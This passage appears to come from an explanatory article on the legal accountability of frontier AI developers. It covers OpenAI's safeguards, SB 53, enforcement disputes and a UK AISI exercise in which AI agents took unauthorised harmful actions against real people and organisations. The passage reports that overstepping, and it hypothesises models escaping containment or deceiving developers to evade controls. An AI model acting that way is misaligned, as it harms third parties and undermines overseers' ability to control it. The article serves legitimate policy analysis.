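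In November OpenAI announced separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and release to the public. Training now takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

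These rules apply before a model reaches the public and don't require a victim or a proven injury, so they fit the risks of advanced AI much better than most court rulings do. But OpenAI chose the incident, investigated itself and wrote the rules, and they don't bind any other developer.

California's SB 53 could give some of OpenAI's promises more force, because it requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. A promise's legal force may therefore depend largely on which document it appears in. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal duties such as those in the EU AI Act. Its separate Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. The FTC's older cases on broken promises might also help if OpenAI misled consumers about its safeguards.

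The third incident happened during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 AISI found that AI agents in the exercise had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* counts such actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards. It found no resulting harm outside the exercise, but acknowledged that the margin between success and failure had been narrow in several cases.

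AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, published an account of it and changed its own procedures. Its staff must now justify giving a model internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. It also advises other evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task. The advice isn't binding, but a court might one day ask why a careful evaluator would ignore it.

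This incident would be hard to sue over. No one seems to have suffered a loss large enough to claim for, so there would have been no underlying claim to support Weil's punitive damages. The principle in *Moffatt* would make AISI responsible for agents it was running, but the developers had supplied the models and let AISI switch off the safeguards. AISI warned that harm may come from agents in internal research, where there is no customer to mislead and no product launch for a regulator to stop.

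Mackenzie Arnold, US policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". According to LawAI, Arnold wants compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use models internally. AISI's openness supports the case for voluntary reporting, but a company with shareholders and competitors has more reason to keep quiet.

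### First cases under the new laws

The new statutes on frontier AI avoid many of these problems because a regulator can enforce them without a victim, but enforcement has barely begun. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaching the EU's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, and it appears to have announced no fines by early December.

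In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it thought this one couldn't. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

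This would have made a good test case. The facts were mostly public, nobody had to prove an injury, and a ruling would have mattered to every large developer with a framework. If a company can decide what an ambiguous promise means after releasing a model, the duty to follow its framework constrains it much less. But only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take the question to court.

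SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" also depends on injury more than the law's subject might suggest. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count without injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If a model reached the internet through a gap in its container without deceiving or injuring anyone, the developer might have no duty to report it, even though this is the sort of precursor from which others could learn most.

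The attorney general's November suit against OpenAI comes closest to a first enforcement case on frontier safety, but it was only weeks old in early December. If a court ruled that OpenAI had broken its own framework, other developers would have more reason to keep their promises, but they might also promise less. A ruling that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care could also apply to developers that had promised very little.
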